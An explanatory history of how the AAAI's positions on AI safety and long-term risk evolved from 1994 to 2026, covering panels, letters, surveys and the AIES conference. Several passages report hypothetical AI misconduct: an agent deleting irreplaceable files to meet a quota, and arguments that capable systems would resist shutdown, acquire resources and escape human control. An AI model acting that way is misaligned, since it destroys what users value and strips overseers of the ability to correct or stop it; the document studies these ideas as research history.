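# How the AAAI's stance on AI safety and ethics changed over time

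## What is the AAAI, and what had it said about the dangers of AI by 2009?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI research in the United States, with members worldwide. It was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. Its first president, Allen Newell, took office in 1979, and its past officers include other founders of the field, such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. The society holds a large annual conference and smaller symposia, and it publishes their proceedings and *AI Magazine*.

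In 2009 a panel convened by the AAAI's president was sceptical that AI could escape human control. The society has since co-founded a conference on AI ethics, hosted workshops on AI safety and adopted an ethics code, and a panel convened by a later president devoted a chapter of its 2025 report to ethics and safety. Whether this apparent change of mind is the society's own depends on who can speak for it, since most of what appears under the AAAI's name is the work of particular members.

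### Who can speak for the AAAI

The AAAI is a California nonprofit corporation. Its bylaws state its purpose as "to promote research in, and responsible use of, artificial intelligence", and place all corporate powers under the direction of an Executive Council. The Council's voting members are the society's officers (president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer) and twelve councillors. The society's members elect four councillors each year for three-year terms. The president chairs the Council and runs the society from day to day under the Council's direction.

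The one power presidents have of their own that bears on AI risk is to set up committees, with the consent of the other officers, to study issues and make recommendations to the Council. The panels behind the 2009 and 2025 reports fit that description. Such a panel's conclusions are advice until the Council acts on them.

The bylaws also limit the Council. As a tax-exempt charity, the AAAI may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or take sides in an election. Neither rule stops it from publishing a view on AI risk.

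The table below lists the society's channels from most to least official. The bylaws settle the order of the upper rows, and the rest are ranked by a judgement of how much control the elected leadership has over the wording.

| Channel | Who chooses the words | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council decision | The Council, by majority vote | The society's own rule or position |
| Committee | Members whom the Council or president appoints | Can act for the Council only where the Council has given it authority |
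| Presidential panel | Researchers whom the president invites | Advice |
| President's address or interview | The president | The personal view of an elected officer |
| Main conference | The authors of papers, subject to review | The society answers for the event, not for each paper |
| Symposium or workshop | Volunteer organisers and their speakers | The society lends its name and publishes papers |
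| *AI Magazine* article | The author, subject to an editor | One person's opinion |

### The record before 2008

Before 2008, the AAAI's closest thing to an official view of AI's future was two policy reports from the 1990s, neither of which was about the dangers of AI.

The first grew out of a meeting in April 1994, which the AAAI organised to help ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set an agenda for basic AI research. The AAAI's president, Barbara Grosz, and its president-elect, Randall Davis, edited *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994) and sent a draft to the society's fellows and officers for comment. The report's committee of thirteen researchers asked for investment in seven areas, including machine learning, perception and reasoning. They said this research could produce four kinds of system: simulated worlds for training, assistants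 that find information, "project coaches" for design teams, and teams of robots.

It discusses safety as an ordinary engineering problem. Robots would have to move safely among people, and researchers needed to know when they could safely use an approximate method of reasoning. The committee even counted looser supervision as progress, writing that AI would let robots "evolve from objects that must be strictly controlled to objects that can be managed".

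*The Role of Intelligent Systems in the National Information Infrastructure* (1995) came from a workshop that the AAAI organised and the National Science Foundation cosponsored. The "national information infrastructure" was the much larger network that the US government expected to succeed the early Internet. Grosz wrote the preface, and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington led the editing. The contributors recommended research in nine areas, mostly to make the network usable by people with no training in computers. They expected software agents to do much of the work on the network "without detailed supervision by people", so they posed research questions about how agents find partners, negotiate and resolve conflicts, but none about harm from unsupervised agents.

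Both reports carry the names of the society and its president, which puts them high in the table, although neither Grosz's preface nor the abstract of the ARPA report mentions a Council vote. Both were also written to seek research funding, so the lack of any mention of loss of control is weak evidence of what AAAI members believed.

Weld's own work shows this weakness. In 1994, the year he sat on the ARPA committee, he and his colleague Oren Etzioni wrote a paper for the AAAI's main conference about how to stop software agents from doing damage. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and its subtitle is "a call to arms". Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe, and that this work had to come before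 anyone released such agents. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

They proposed two kinds of constraint for a planning program, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A "dont-disturb" constraint means that wherever a condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the plan. For instance, every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist. A "restore" constraint is weaker because the condition may fail along the way, but it must hold again at the end unless the goal rules that out. The priorities follow Asimov in part, with dont-disturb constraints overriding the user's orders and the user's orders overriding restore constraints.

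Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect of that action against each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can try to resolve it in three ways. It can establish that the effect was already true at the start, so the action makes nothing worse. It can arrange circumstances in which the action doesn't have the harmful effect. It can take a further step that keeps the constraint true, such as copying the file to tape. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another plan. If there is none, the agent refuses the order.

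All this depends on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely and correctly, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has predictable results. Weld and Etzioni admitted that their work raised more questions than it answered. Safety researchers still work on the problem they described, in which an agent follows an instruction and wrecks something its user cares about. The paper was their own work and not a statement by the AAAI, although Weld served on its Executive Council in a term that ended in 1997.

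*AI Magazine* had published on ethics earlier still. In *Reloading a Human Memory*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby (1985) warned that it would be naive to expect no public interest in regulating or constraining AI research, and urged researchers to prepare for open debate about whether they should be doing the work at all. A year later, the magazine published *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* by Michael LaChat (1986), who taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio. LaChat argued that a machine with a personality was possible in principle, and asked whether anyone ought to build one. He observed that AI researchers who took up ethics tended to look at the effects on society, while he was concerned with the machine. He reasoned that if a personal intelligence needs the capacity to feel pain, the experimenter who creates one will cause pain, and he compared the case with the protections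 that medicine gives human subjects. He also discussed Frankenstein and the robot revolt in the play *R.U.R.*, mainly as evidence of a long religious unease about playing God.

The phrase "machine ethics" seems to go back to a 1987 article in the magazine by Mitchell Waldrop, according to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*. In November 2005, the AAAI's fall symposium series in Arlington, Virginia, included a meeting titled Machine Ethics, one of eight held in parallel. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired it. The AAAI's contents page for the symposium (2005) lists nineteen papers, and judging by their titles, most are about how to give a machine moral reasoning. One is on "deontological machine ethics", another is on a utilitarian robot, and another is on deontic logic, the formal logic of duty and permission.

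Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted a paper to the meeting, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of machines far more intelligent than people. The organisers rejected it and offered him a poster instead. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that the published papers hardly touched the practical challenges that intelligent machines would pose, such as near-total unemployment, and that the one paper to discuss such warnings did so only to rebut them. He also objected that almost every proposal relied on logic, whereas a machine that learns from rewards would need its ethics built into those rewards. Hibbard had a grievance, but the list of titles largely supports his first complaint. However, a volunteer committee chose the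 papers, so the selection is weak evidence of the AAAI's own views.

Before 2008, the AAAI had no identifiable position on the dangers of AI. People had written about those dangers in its publications for more than twenty years, while the AAAI had used its official reports to call for more and better AI.

### The presidential panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was president of the AAAI from 2007 to 2009. His presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), discussed the technical problem of building agents that cope with an incomplete picture of the world. That year he also convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair.

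The AAAI gave its reasons for convening the panel in the terms of reference on the panel's web page. These cite the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more capable successors, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had predicted a "singularity", and films about rebellious machines. The AAAI argued that, with such anxiety widespread, the scientific community should give the subject more thought. The panel was to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave. The New York Times (2009) reported that Horvitz believed computer scientists had to respond to the talk of superintelligent machines, and quoted him as saying, "Technologists are replacing religion".

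The panel had twenty-five members, including its chairs. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden and Etzioni, who co-wrote the First Law paper. Eight led the AAAI at some point: Grosz, David Waltz, Tom Mitchell, Alan Mackworth and Horvitz by 2009, and Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich and Selman afterwards. The panel could not bind the AAAI, but it was not a fringe group within the society. It was to assess the ideas of Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, neither of whom was on the panel.

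After several months of email and telephone discussion, nineteen of the panellists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The AAAI panel's chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genetic material. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that both meetings were about scientists taking social responsibility, and that the chairs hoped for a report as crisp as the biologists'. But the biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium on the research, because they had just gained the ability to modify genes. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought any urgency was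 a perception among non-experts.

Three subgroups divided the work. Milind Tambe's subgroup took nearer-term problems and wanted more research on protecting privacy, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also foresaw criminals and hostile governments using AI, for instance in malware that learns about its victims for a long time before acting. The chairs knew of no such attack yet, but recommended research on defenses before one occurred. Waltz's subgroup took ethics and law. It considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, what happens when such systems advise on medical treatment or choose targets for weapons, and how people will respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

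The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", led by David McAllester, considered long-term risk. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

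The panellists also felt that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and to classify its possible forms, because this technical work would help to establish how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

The public heard a different account. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced a one-hour session on 15 July 2009, at a large international AI conference in Pasadena, where panel members presented highlights. Ten days later the Times ran its story under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. It opened with a robot that can open doors, computer viruses that no one can stop and Predator drones. It described scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether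 to limit research, though the interim report later proposed no limits. The story also reported that the researchers had generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligence.

### Was the panel dismissive?

The interim report reappeared under the same title, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), as a chapter of the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the editors printed two replies with it. Itamar Arel, a computer scientist, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment with its own progress. Researchers had seen no breakthrough, so they were judging the future by the narrow systems they had. Arel argued that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that "simply dismissing such scenarios" could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was milder. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people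 and machines was important, and added that talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster.

Arel's word fits the advice on outreach. The subgroup wanted to reassure the public about the low likelihood of an event that some panellists thought nobody had properly defined. Those panellists also wanted researchers to study how likely it was, and the reassurance should have waited for that study. The report also introduces the fear of losing control through popular novels and films, which can easily make a worry look unserious, although the panel did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion.

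The panel as a whole is probably best described as sceptical and unhurried; "dismissive" goes too far. The AAAI took the subject seriously enough to put twenty-five senior researchers on it, and research on verifying what complex systems will do is safety research. The members also disagreed with one another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked that summer to McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that reported scepticism, and described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Selman later summarised the panel's view in the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, saying that the field needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency".

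A more damaging complaint is that the panel published almost none of its reasoning. Readers who looked for the grounds of its scepticism found nothing to assess, and the interim report supports their complaint. It recommends sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but does not give that rationale. It includes no probabilities or dates, does not say how many members agreed, and answers no particular argument of Good's or Vinge's. The only ground a reader can make out is the slow pace of progress, which appears in the passage about Asilomar, where the chairs were explaining why their meeting was less urgent than the biologists'. Under its terms of reference, the panel was also supposed to look at the timing of AI successes up to and beyond human level. One subgroup was originally titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the interim report lists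 its subject as "Shorter-Term Challenges".

The panel's full final report, which might have supplied the missing arguments, seems never to have come out. In August 2009 the chairs wrote that it had "not yet been issued", and the 2012 reprint has the same sentence. Microsoft Research's entry for the study has only "highlights". In 2026 the AAAI's page still linked to just two documents from the panel, the chairs' 2009 report and the slides from Pasadena.

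## How did the AAAI's leaders and panels treat long-term risk after 2009?

The 2009 panel saw no great urgency, and the only visible reason was the slow pace of AI. Within about five years, that reason had begun to weaken. In undated slides for a talk on the intelligence explosion, Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalled the panel's view and then wrote "5 years later", which places the talk around 2014. Selman reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" and that progress now seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

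Selman's main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods of reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings, but nothing could. Selman said that even Stanley, a celebrated driverless car of 2005, drove "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to those methods. He also pointed to the success of neural networks, to human knowledge gathered by crowdsourcing, and to commercial investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

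He conceded that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had moved on before computers became powerful enough to use them. The 2009 panel was therefore not well placed to reassure the public about the next fifty years, because researchers had missed the most important advance of the five years that followed.

Selman did not think human-level AI was certain. He doubted, for instance, whether machines would acquire the common sense to work out what "it" means in a sentence about a ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". He also saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but the technologies inside them, such as face recognition, already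 existed or had peaceful uses. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

Selman was speaking for himself, several years before he became AAAI president in 2020, and his "good fraction" was only an impression. But he had helped write the 2009 report, so his view that opinion had shifted carries some weight.

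### The One Hundred Year Study

Eric Horvitz, who had convened the panel, concluded that its questions were too large for a single study. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that he wanted a programme that could keep returning to them for a century. He took the proposal to Stanford University early in 2014 because he thought a university would be the most stable host. Stanford accepted it that June. A standing committee runs the study, known as AI100, and recruits a new panel every five years to report on AI and its effects. The project still traces its origins to the AAAI panel.

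Horvitz listed eighteen topics for the study, ranging from privacy to the philosophy of mind and including "Loss of control of AI systems". The 2009 panel had reported scepticism about such outcomes, but Horvitz asked whether they were possible, what paths might lead to them and what research would make them less likely. Under the heading of safety and autonomy, he disclosed that the 2009 panel had reviewed work on formal, modern versions of Asimov's laws of robotics, which its interim report had not mentioned.

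Horvitz expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced. He also wrote that anxieties about losing control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and hoped that research might ease them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. The 2009 panel had also wanted to reassure people, but Horvitz now presented reassurance as one possible result of the research. The study belongs to Stanford, so its reports represent the AAAI's position even less than a presidential panel's reports do.

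### Research priorities and a president's view, 2015–2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Later that year the AAAI's own magazine printed the accompanying agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, wrote the agenda with Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark.

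Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still behave badly. Security is protection against attack, and control is people's ability to correct a system after it has started to go wrong. They applied all four to both present systems and far more capable ones. In the long-term part, they argued that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. They cited the 2009 panel both for its scepticism and for its call for more research. The article represented only their own views, but it presented loss of control to the AAAI's members as a set of research problems.

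Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of the AAAI at the time. He and Horvitz set out their own view in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a larger computing society. They took five kinds of risk seriously:

- errors in the software
- cyberattacks
- systems that carry out an instruction literally and not as the person meant it
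- failures when control passes between a machine and a person
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Dietterich and Horvitz were much less concerned about superintelligence than about nearer problems. They argued that a sudden runaway, in which machines redesign themselves without limit, conflicted with what computer scientists know about how hard learning and reasoning problems are. They allowed that self-design might produce large jumps in ability, and they wanted researchers to keep studying loss of control even if they judged the risk very small and remote. Their position was close to the 2009 panel's, but unlike the panel, they gave a reason for their doubt.

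Dietterich's presidential address of February 2016, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, discussed engineering methods that designers could use whatever they thought about superintelligence. He was concerned with AI in high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and he distinguished the uncertainties that designers have represented in a system's model of the world from those they never thought of. To handle the first kind, a system can choose actions that do tolerably well even if its estimates are off. The second kind is harder to handle, and his suggestions included combining several different models and watching for signs that the system is in a situation unlike any it has encountered before.

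### The presidents' letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which an online forum reposted as *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories described a race to build "digital minds" that even their creators could not reliably control.

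In April, nineteen past, current and incoming leaders of the AAAI published a letter of their own, which the AAAI posted on its website. Francesca Rossi of IBM signed as the sitting president and Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon University as president-elect. Every president since 1999 signed, along with several earlier ones. Seven of the nineteen, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, had sat on the 2009 panel.

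They offered "a balanced perspective" that began with the benefits, such as cancer screening and the prediction of protein structures. The risks they named were errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They did not mention loss of human control or a pause.

The presidents mostly asked for research, access and openness. They wanted governments to give scientists the means to study large models, encourage good practice in risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They asked companies to let university researchers use their models and to share information about their safety work. They also asked the AAAI and its members to expand their work on safety, ethics and social effects and to give these subjects a place at the main conferences. In this last request, they mentioned research on AI's "short-term and longer-term effects",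 which was the closest they came to discussing long-term risk.

A government that regulates applications sets rules for a medical or hiring system when someone puts it to use. The pause letter's signatories wanted to pause training because they thought building more powerful general systems was dangerous, whatever their use. The presidents' approach makes sense if the main harms are the five they listed, but it does little about a system that is dangerous before anyone deploys it.

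The letter's omissions are weak evidence of what each of its nineteen signatories believed, because they could sign only what all of them accepted, and some had written about loss of control elsewhere. The letter was also not an AAAI decision. The signatories wrote as "researchers who have served in leadership positions" and added that their views did not necessarily reflect those of their institutions. Still, no other document carries the names of so many AAAI presidents, and it is the best available evidence of the views of the society's leadership as a group. In the spring of 2023, they were willing to ask together for more safety research, but not for a halt.

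### The 2025 panel

Rossi convened her own presidential panel in the summer of 2024 and announced its report at the AAAI's main conference the following year, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). She chose 24 experienced researchers, who held monthly calls and met for a day in January 2025. Seven were former AAAI presidents. At least six had served on the 2009 panel: Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Oren Etzioni, Alan Mackworth and Milind Tambe.

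The report, *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), has seventeen chapters on subjects from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics. One or more panel members chaired each chapter. One chapter covers ethics and safety, and another covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon. The chapter's first takeaway was that the risks had become more urgent and interconnected, and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them". That same year the AAAI gave Russell its award for AI for the benefit of humanity, recognizing his work on provably beneficial AI and his part in founding the field of AI safety.

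Conitzer and Russell also gave a historical explanation for why AI researchers had been so slow to take up long-term risk. The field had been through several "winters", when funding and respect fell after researchers promised too much. Those who stayed learned not to speculate about the future, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did it instead. If Conitzer and Russell are right, the scepticism of 2009 came partly from professional caution, not only from evidence. Selman's slides support their account, since he recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. But Russell was hardly a neutral source, since he had argued for years that the field was neglecting this risk.

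Conitzer and Russell then argued that people find it hard to state their objectives correctly, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A very capable system is therefore likely to pursue a goal that differs from what people want. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, so people might be unable to stop it. They called loss of control the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than humans, and quoted Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

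Conitzer and Russell did not present this as the view of the whole field. They described two communities, one concerned with future catastrophe and the other with present harms such as discrimination. They reported a suspicion in the second community that companies talk up extreme dangers to seem important and to distract from the damage they are already doing. Conitzer and Russell doubted that companies gain much by saying their product could end humanity, but agreed that a sense of inevitability could prevent an effective response. They considered the split artificial because both communities were concerned with safety and ethics. AI was already unsafe in some ways, and it would be wrong to build a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

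Much of the chapter is about harms that were already occurring, including live deepfakes in romance scams and autonomous weapons. In one case, researchers had taken a system for designing harmless molecules, flipped a sign in its objective and obtained highly toxic ones. The chapter also covers alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. Conitzer and Russell noted that developers could now steer a model partly by giving it principles in plain English, which most researchers would have laughed at five years before, but they judged the existing methods "extremely brittle". One of their research questions is what early warning signs there might be "that AI systems are escaping human control".

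Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International, who chaired the chapter on evaluation, asked for ways to test the safety of AI agents that act in the world. Mackworth, who served on the 2009 panel, chaired the chapter on robots and other embodied AI. He saw "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that perform at human level "or beyond".

### What the survey found

The panel also surveyed the AAAI's members and wider community, and 475 people responded. Seventy-six per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Asked to choose, 77 per cent prioritised "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents did not support halting AGI research until there are ways to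 control such systems fully, though a notable minority did.

The first of these results attracted the most attention and is easy to misread, because a person can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will reach AGI and still expect another method to get there soon. RTInsights also reported that 84 per cent thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Both figures reflect views about methods, not about how dangerous AGI would be. The question of whether to seek a good balance of risk and benefit or pursue AGI directly is not much more informative, because few people would say they oppose an acceptable level of risk.

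On ethics and safety, the respondents focused more on present-day problems than the chapter's chairs did. Their top concerns were misinformation (75 per cent), privacy (59 per cent) and responsibility (49 per cent). About 72 per cent favoured technical research as a way to make AI safer, and 61 per cent favoured regulation. Fifty-six per cent thought that people working on short-term ethics and on long-term risk should coordinate more. These figures support Conitzer and Russell's case for bringing the two groups together, but they do not show that most AAAI members shared the chairs' concern about loss of control.

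The survey results may also not represent the AAAI's membership. People chose whether to take part, and then which subjects to answer questions about. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter correspond to whole numbers of people if 160 answered, which suggests that only about a third of the 475 respondents did. Those who picked the subject probably cared about it more than the average member. Mackworth warned about this bias in his own chapter, where 31 per cent of respondents had answered the questions. Two thirds of all respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research laboratory, so the people building the largest models were probably a small part of the sample. Some chapters nevertheless report the results as the opinion of "the AAAI community".

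Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the doubts about AGI to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, although the panel had 24 members besides Rossi and the hundreds were survey respondents. A disclaimer in the AAAI report describes the findings as the opinions of the panel members and not those of "their institutions or companies", and does not mention the AAAI itself. The society's staff ran the survey and its name is on the cover, but Rossi's introduction does not mention a vote of the Executive Council, so the report has the same standing as the one from 2009.

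The report also describes AI's abilities as they stood in early 2025. Its chapter on factual accuracy, for example, notes that in December 2024 the best models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on a test of simple facts. According to the third AI100 report, as summarised in Lucy Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), by November 2026 AI was transforming mathematics and software development, fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach. The AI100 panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but thought that it was running short of data and computing power, and that developers were turning to systems that spend longer reasoning about each problem. The AAAI asked its respondents about "current approaches", and it is hard to say whether that term covers this shift.

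### After the report

The AAAI followed up with public discussions. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) advertised a free webinar on AGI in June 2025 that brought together Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University, with Rossi as moderator. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion among the same four that December. Horvitz, whose own panel had advised calming the public sixteen years earlier, was now discussing AGI under the AAAI's name with Russell, one of the best-known advocates of taking its dangers seriously.

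Stephen Smith, who followed Rossi as president, had signed the 2023 letter. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, the president-elect, sat on Rossi's panel and then chaired the twelve-person panel behind the 2026 AI100 report (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). One of that report's takeaways is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", which almost reverses the 2009 interim report's references to novels and films. However, Wooldridge's panel worked for Stanford, and the takeaway does not list loss of control among those risks.

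## What conferences and workshops on ethics and safety has the AAAI supported?

Volunteers ran a workshop on ethics at each of the AAAI's main conferences from 2015 to 2017, and symposia on related themes in its spring series from 2016 to 2018. When AAAI leaders wrote in April 2023 asking the society to give safety and ethics a place at its main conferences, members had been meeting on those subjects under its name for eight years.

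The last of these symposia, held at Stanford University in March 2018, was called "AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents". Francesca Rossi, who later convened the 2025 panel, organised it with Brent Venable of Tulane University and the Australian researcher Toby Walsh. It was one of eight symposia that spring, most of them on technical subjects such as robotics and reinforcement learning. These meetings are small, and *Fall News from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) put the usual attendance at the autumn symposia at 40 to 75 people. They show that some members cared about the subject and that AAAI was willing to host such meetings.

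### The founding of AIES

The same news pages announced that the AAAI and the ACM were starting the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The two organizations cited growing concerns about "value alignment, data handling and bias, regulations, and workforce displacement". They argued that only a multidisciplinary effort could address these concerns, and they wanted it to take place "in a scientific context".

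The first call for papers, which the ACM's special interest group on AI published as *New Conference* (2017), listed twelve topics. Most were about fairness, trust, law and jobs, but two were "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". The AAAI was now inviting papers on how to control AI, eight years after its presidential panel had wanted to reassure the public about loss of control. However, the call did not explain either topic, and "Controlling AI" could also cover ordinary engineering.

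AIES first met in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018, just before the main AAAI conference in the same city. Its programme had four areas. Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, chaired the one on AI; the Harvard economist Jason Furman chaired jobs; Gary Marchant of Arizona State University chaired law; and Huw Price of Cambridge chaired philosophy.

Only Rossi was an AI researcher. The steering committee had closer ties to the two societies. It included Subbarao Kambhampati, then the AAAI's president, and Vincent Conitzer, who later co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of the 2025 report. Registration sold out at more than 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

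The programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists six sponsors. The Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, existed largely to address long-term risk. The others were IBM, DeepMind's ethics group, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University.

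The conference opened with a public panel at Tulane on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Venable moderated, and the speakers were Furman, the ethicists Paula Boddington and Wendell Wallach, and Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. The panel's description in the AIES guide repeated the conference's list of concerns, from value alignment to jobs, but did not mention superhuman machines. The organisers may have chosen the title to attract an audience, but they were still willing to present the subject to the public under the names of two large scientific societies.

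### Growth and separation

AIES was small in its early years, with 162 submissions and 61 acceptances in 2018 and 237 submissions and 68 acceptances in 2023. Submissions then more than tripled in two years. The programme guide for the 2025 meeting in Madrid, *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025), reports 748 submissions and 238 acceptances, both records. The conference chairs called that year's selection the most competitive yet, but their own table shows that AIES accepted a smaller share of submissions in 2023 (29 per cent) than in 2025 (32 per cent).

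By 2022, AIES had also separated from the main conference, which meets in winter. Myhuiban's conference listing *AIES 2022* places that year's meeting in Oxford in August. AIES's *Seventh AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2024) places the 2024 meeting in San José in October, and the next two were also in October. The 2025 programme chairs described AIES as a "full-fledged, independent conference".

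AIES is independent of the main conference, but its ties to the AAAI have grown closer, and the society supports it directly with its own staff and press. The ACM published the proceedings at first. The archive menu on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) links to the ACM's library for 2018 to 2022 and to the AAAI's website for 2024 and 2025, and the AAAI Press published the 2026 volumes. The chairs in Madrid thanked the AAAI's staff for "much of the heavy lifting". On the 2026 registration page, the AAAI (2026) calls AIES one of its "flagship conferences" and leaves the ACM out of the main heading, although the ACM remains a partner.

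### From superhuman intelligence to geopolitics

The ninth AIES, in Malmö on 12–14 October 2026, had a rather different character from the first. Its panel discussion was titled "Who Sets the Terms? AI Governance as Geopolitics". As Smith (2026), in *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*, reported, the four keynote speakers took up deregulation and human rights, AI in the Nordic public sector, the limits of "responsible AI", and lessons from computer security. The six paper sessions covered:

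- bias and discrimination
- work and education
- law and accountability
- health and care
- auditing and evaluation
- generative AI and human vulnerability

None of the sessions was about long-term risk.

The papers' titles also support this. The table compares the 32 papers presented as talks in 2018, from AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)*, with 85 papers from 2026. The 2026 papers are the first 21 or 22 in each of the four volumes of proceedings, which the AAAI Press published as Main Track I to IV. The volumes are ordered by authors' surnames, so the sample should not favour any subject.

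| What the title is about | 2018 (of 32) | 2026 (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| AI that resists correction, AGI, superintelligence, or a race to build powerful AI | 2 | 0 |
| Aligning AI with people's values, or human oversight of AI | 1 | 8 |
| Giving machines moral judgement | 6 | 2 |
| Other subjects, mostly present or near-term uses and harms | 23 | 75 |

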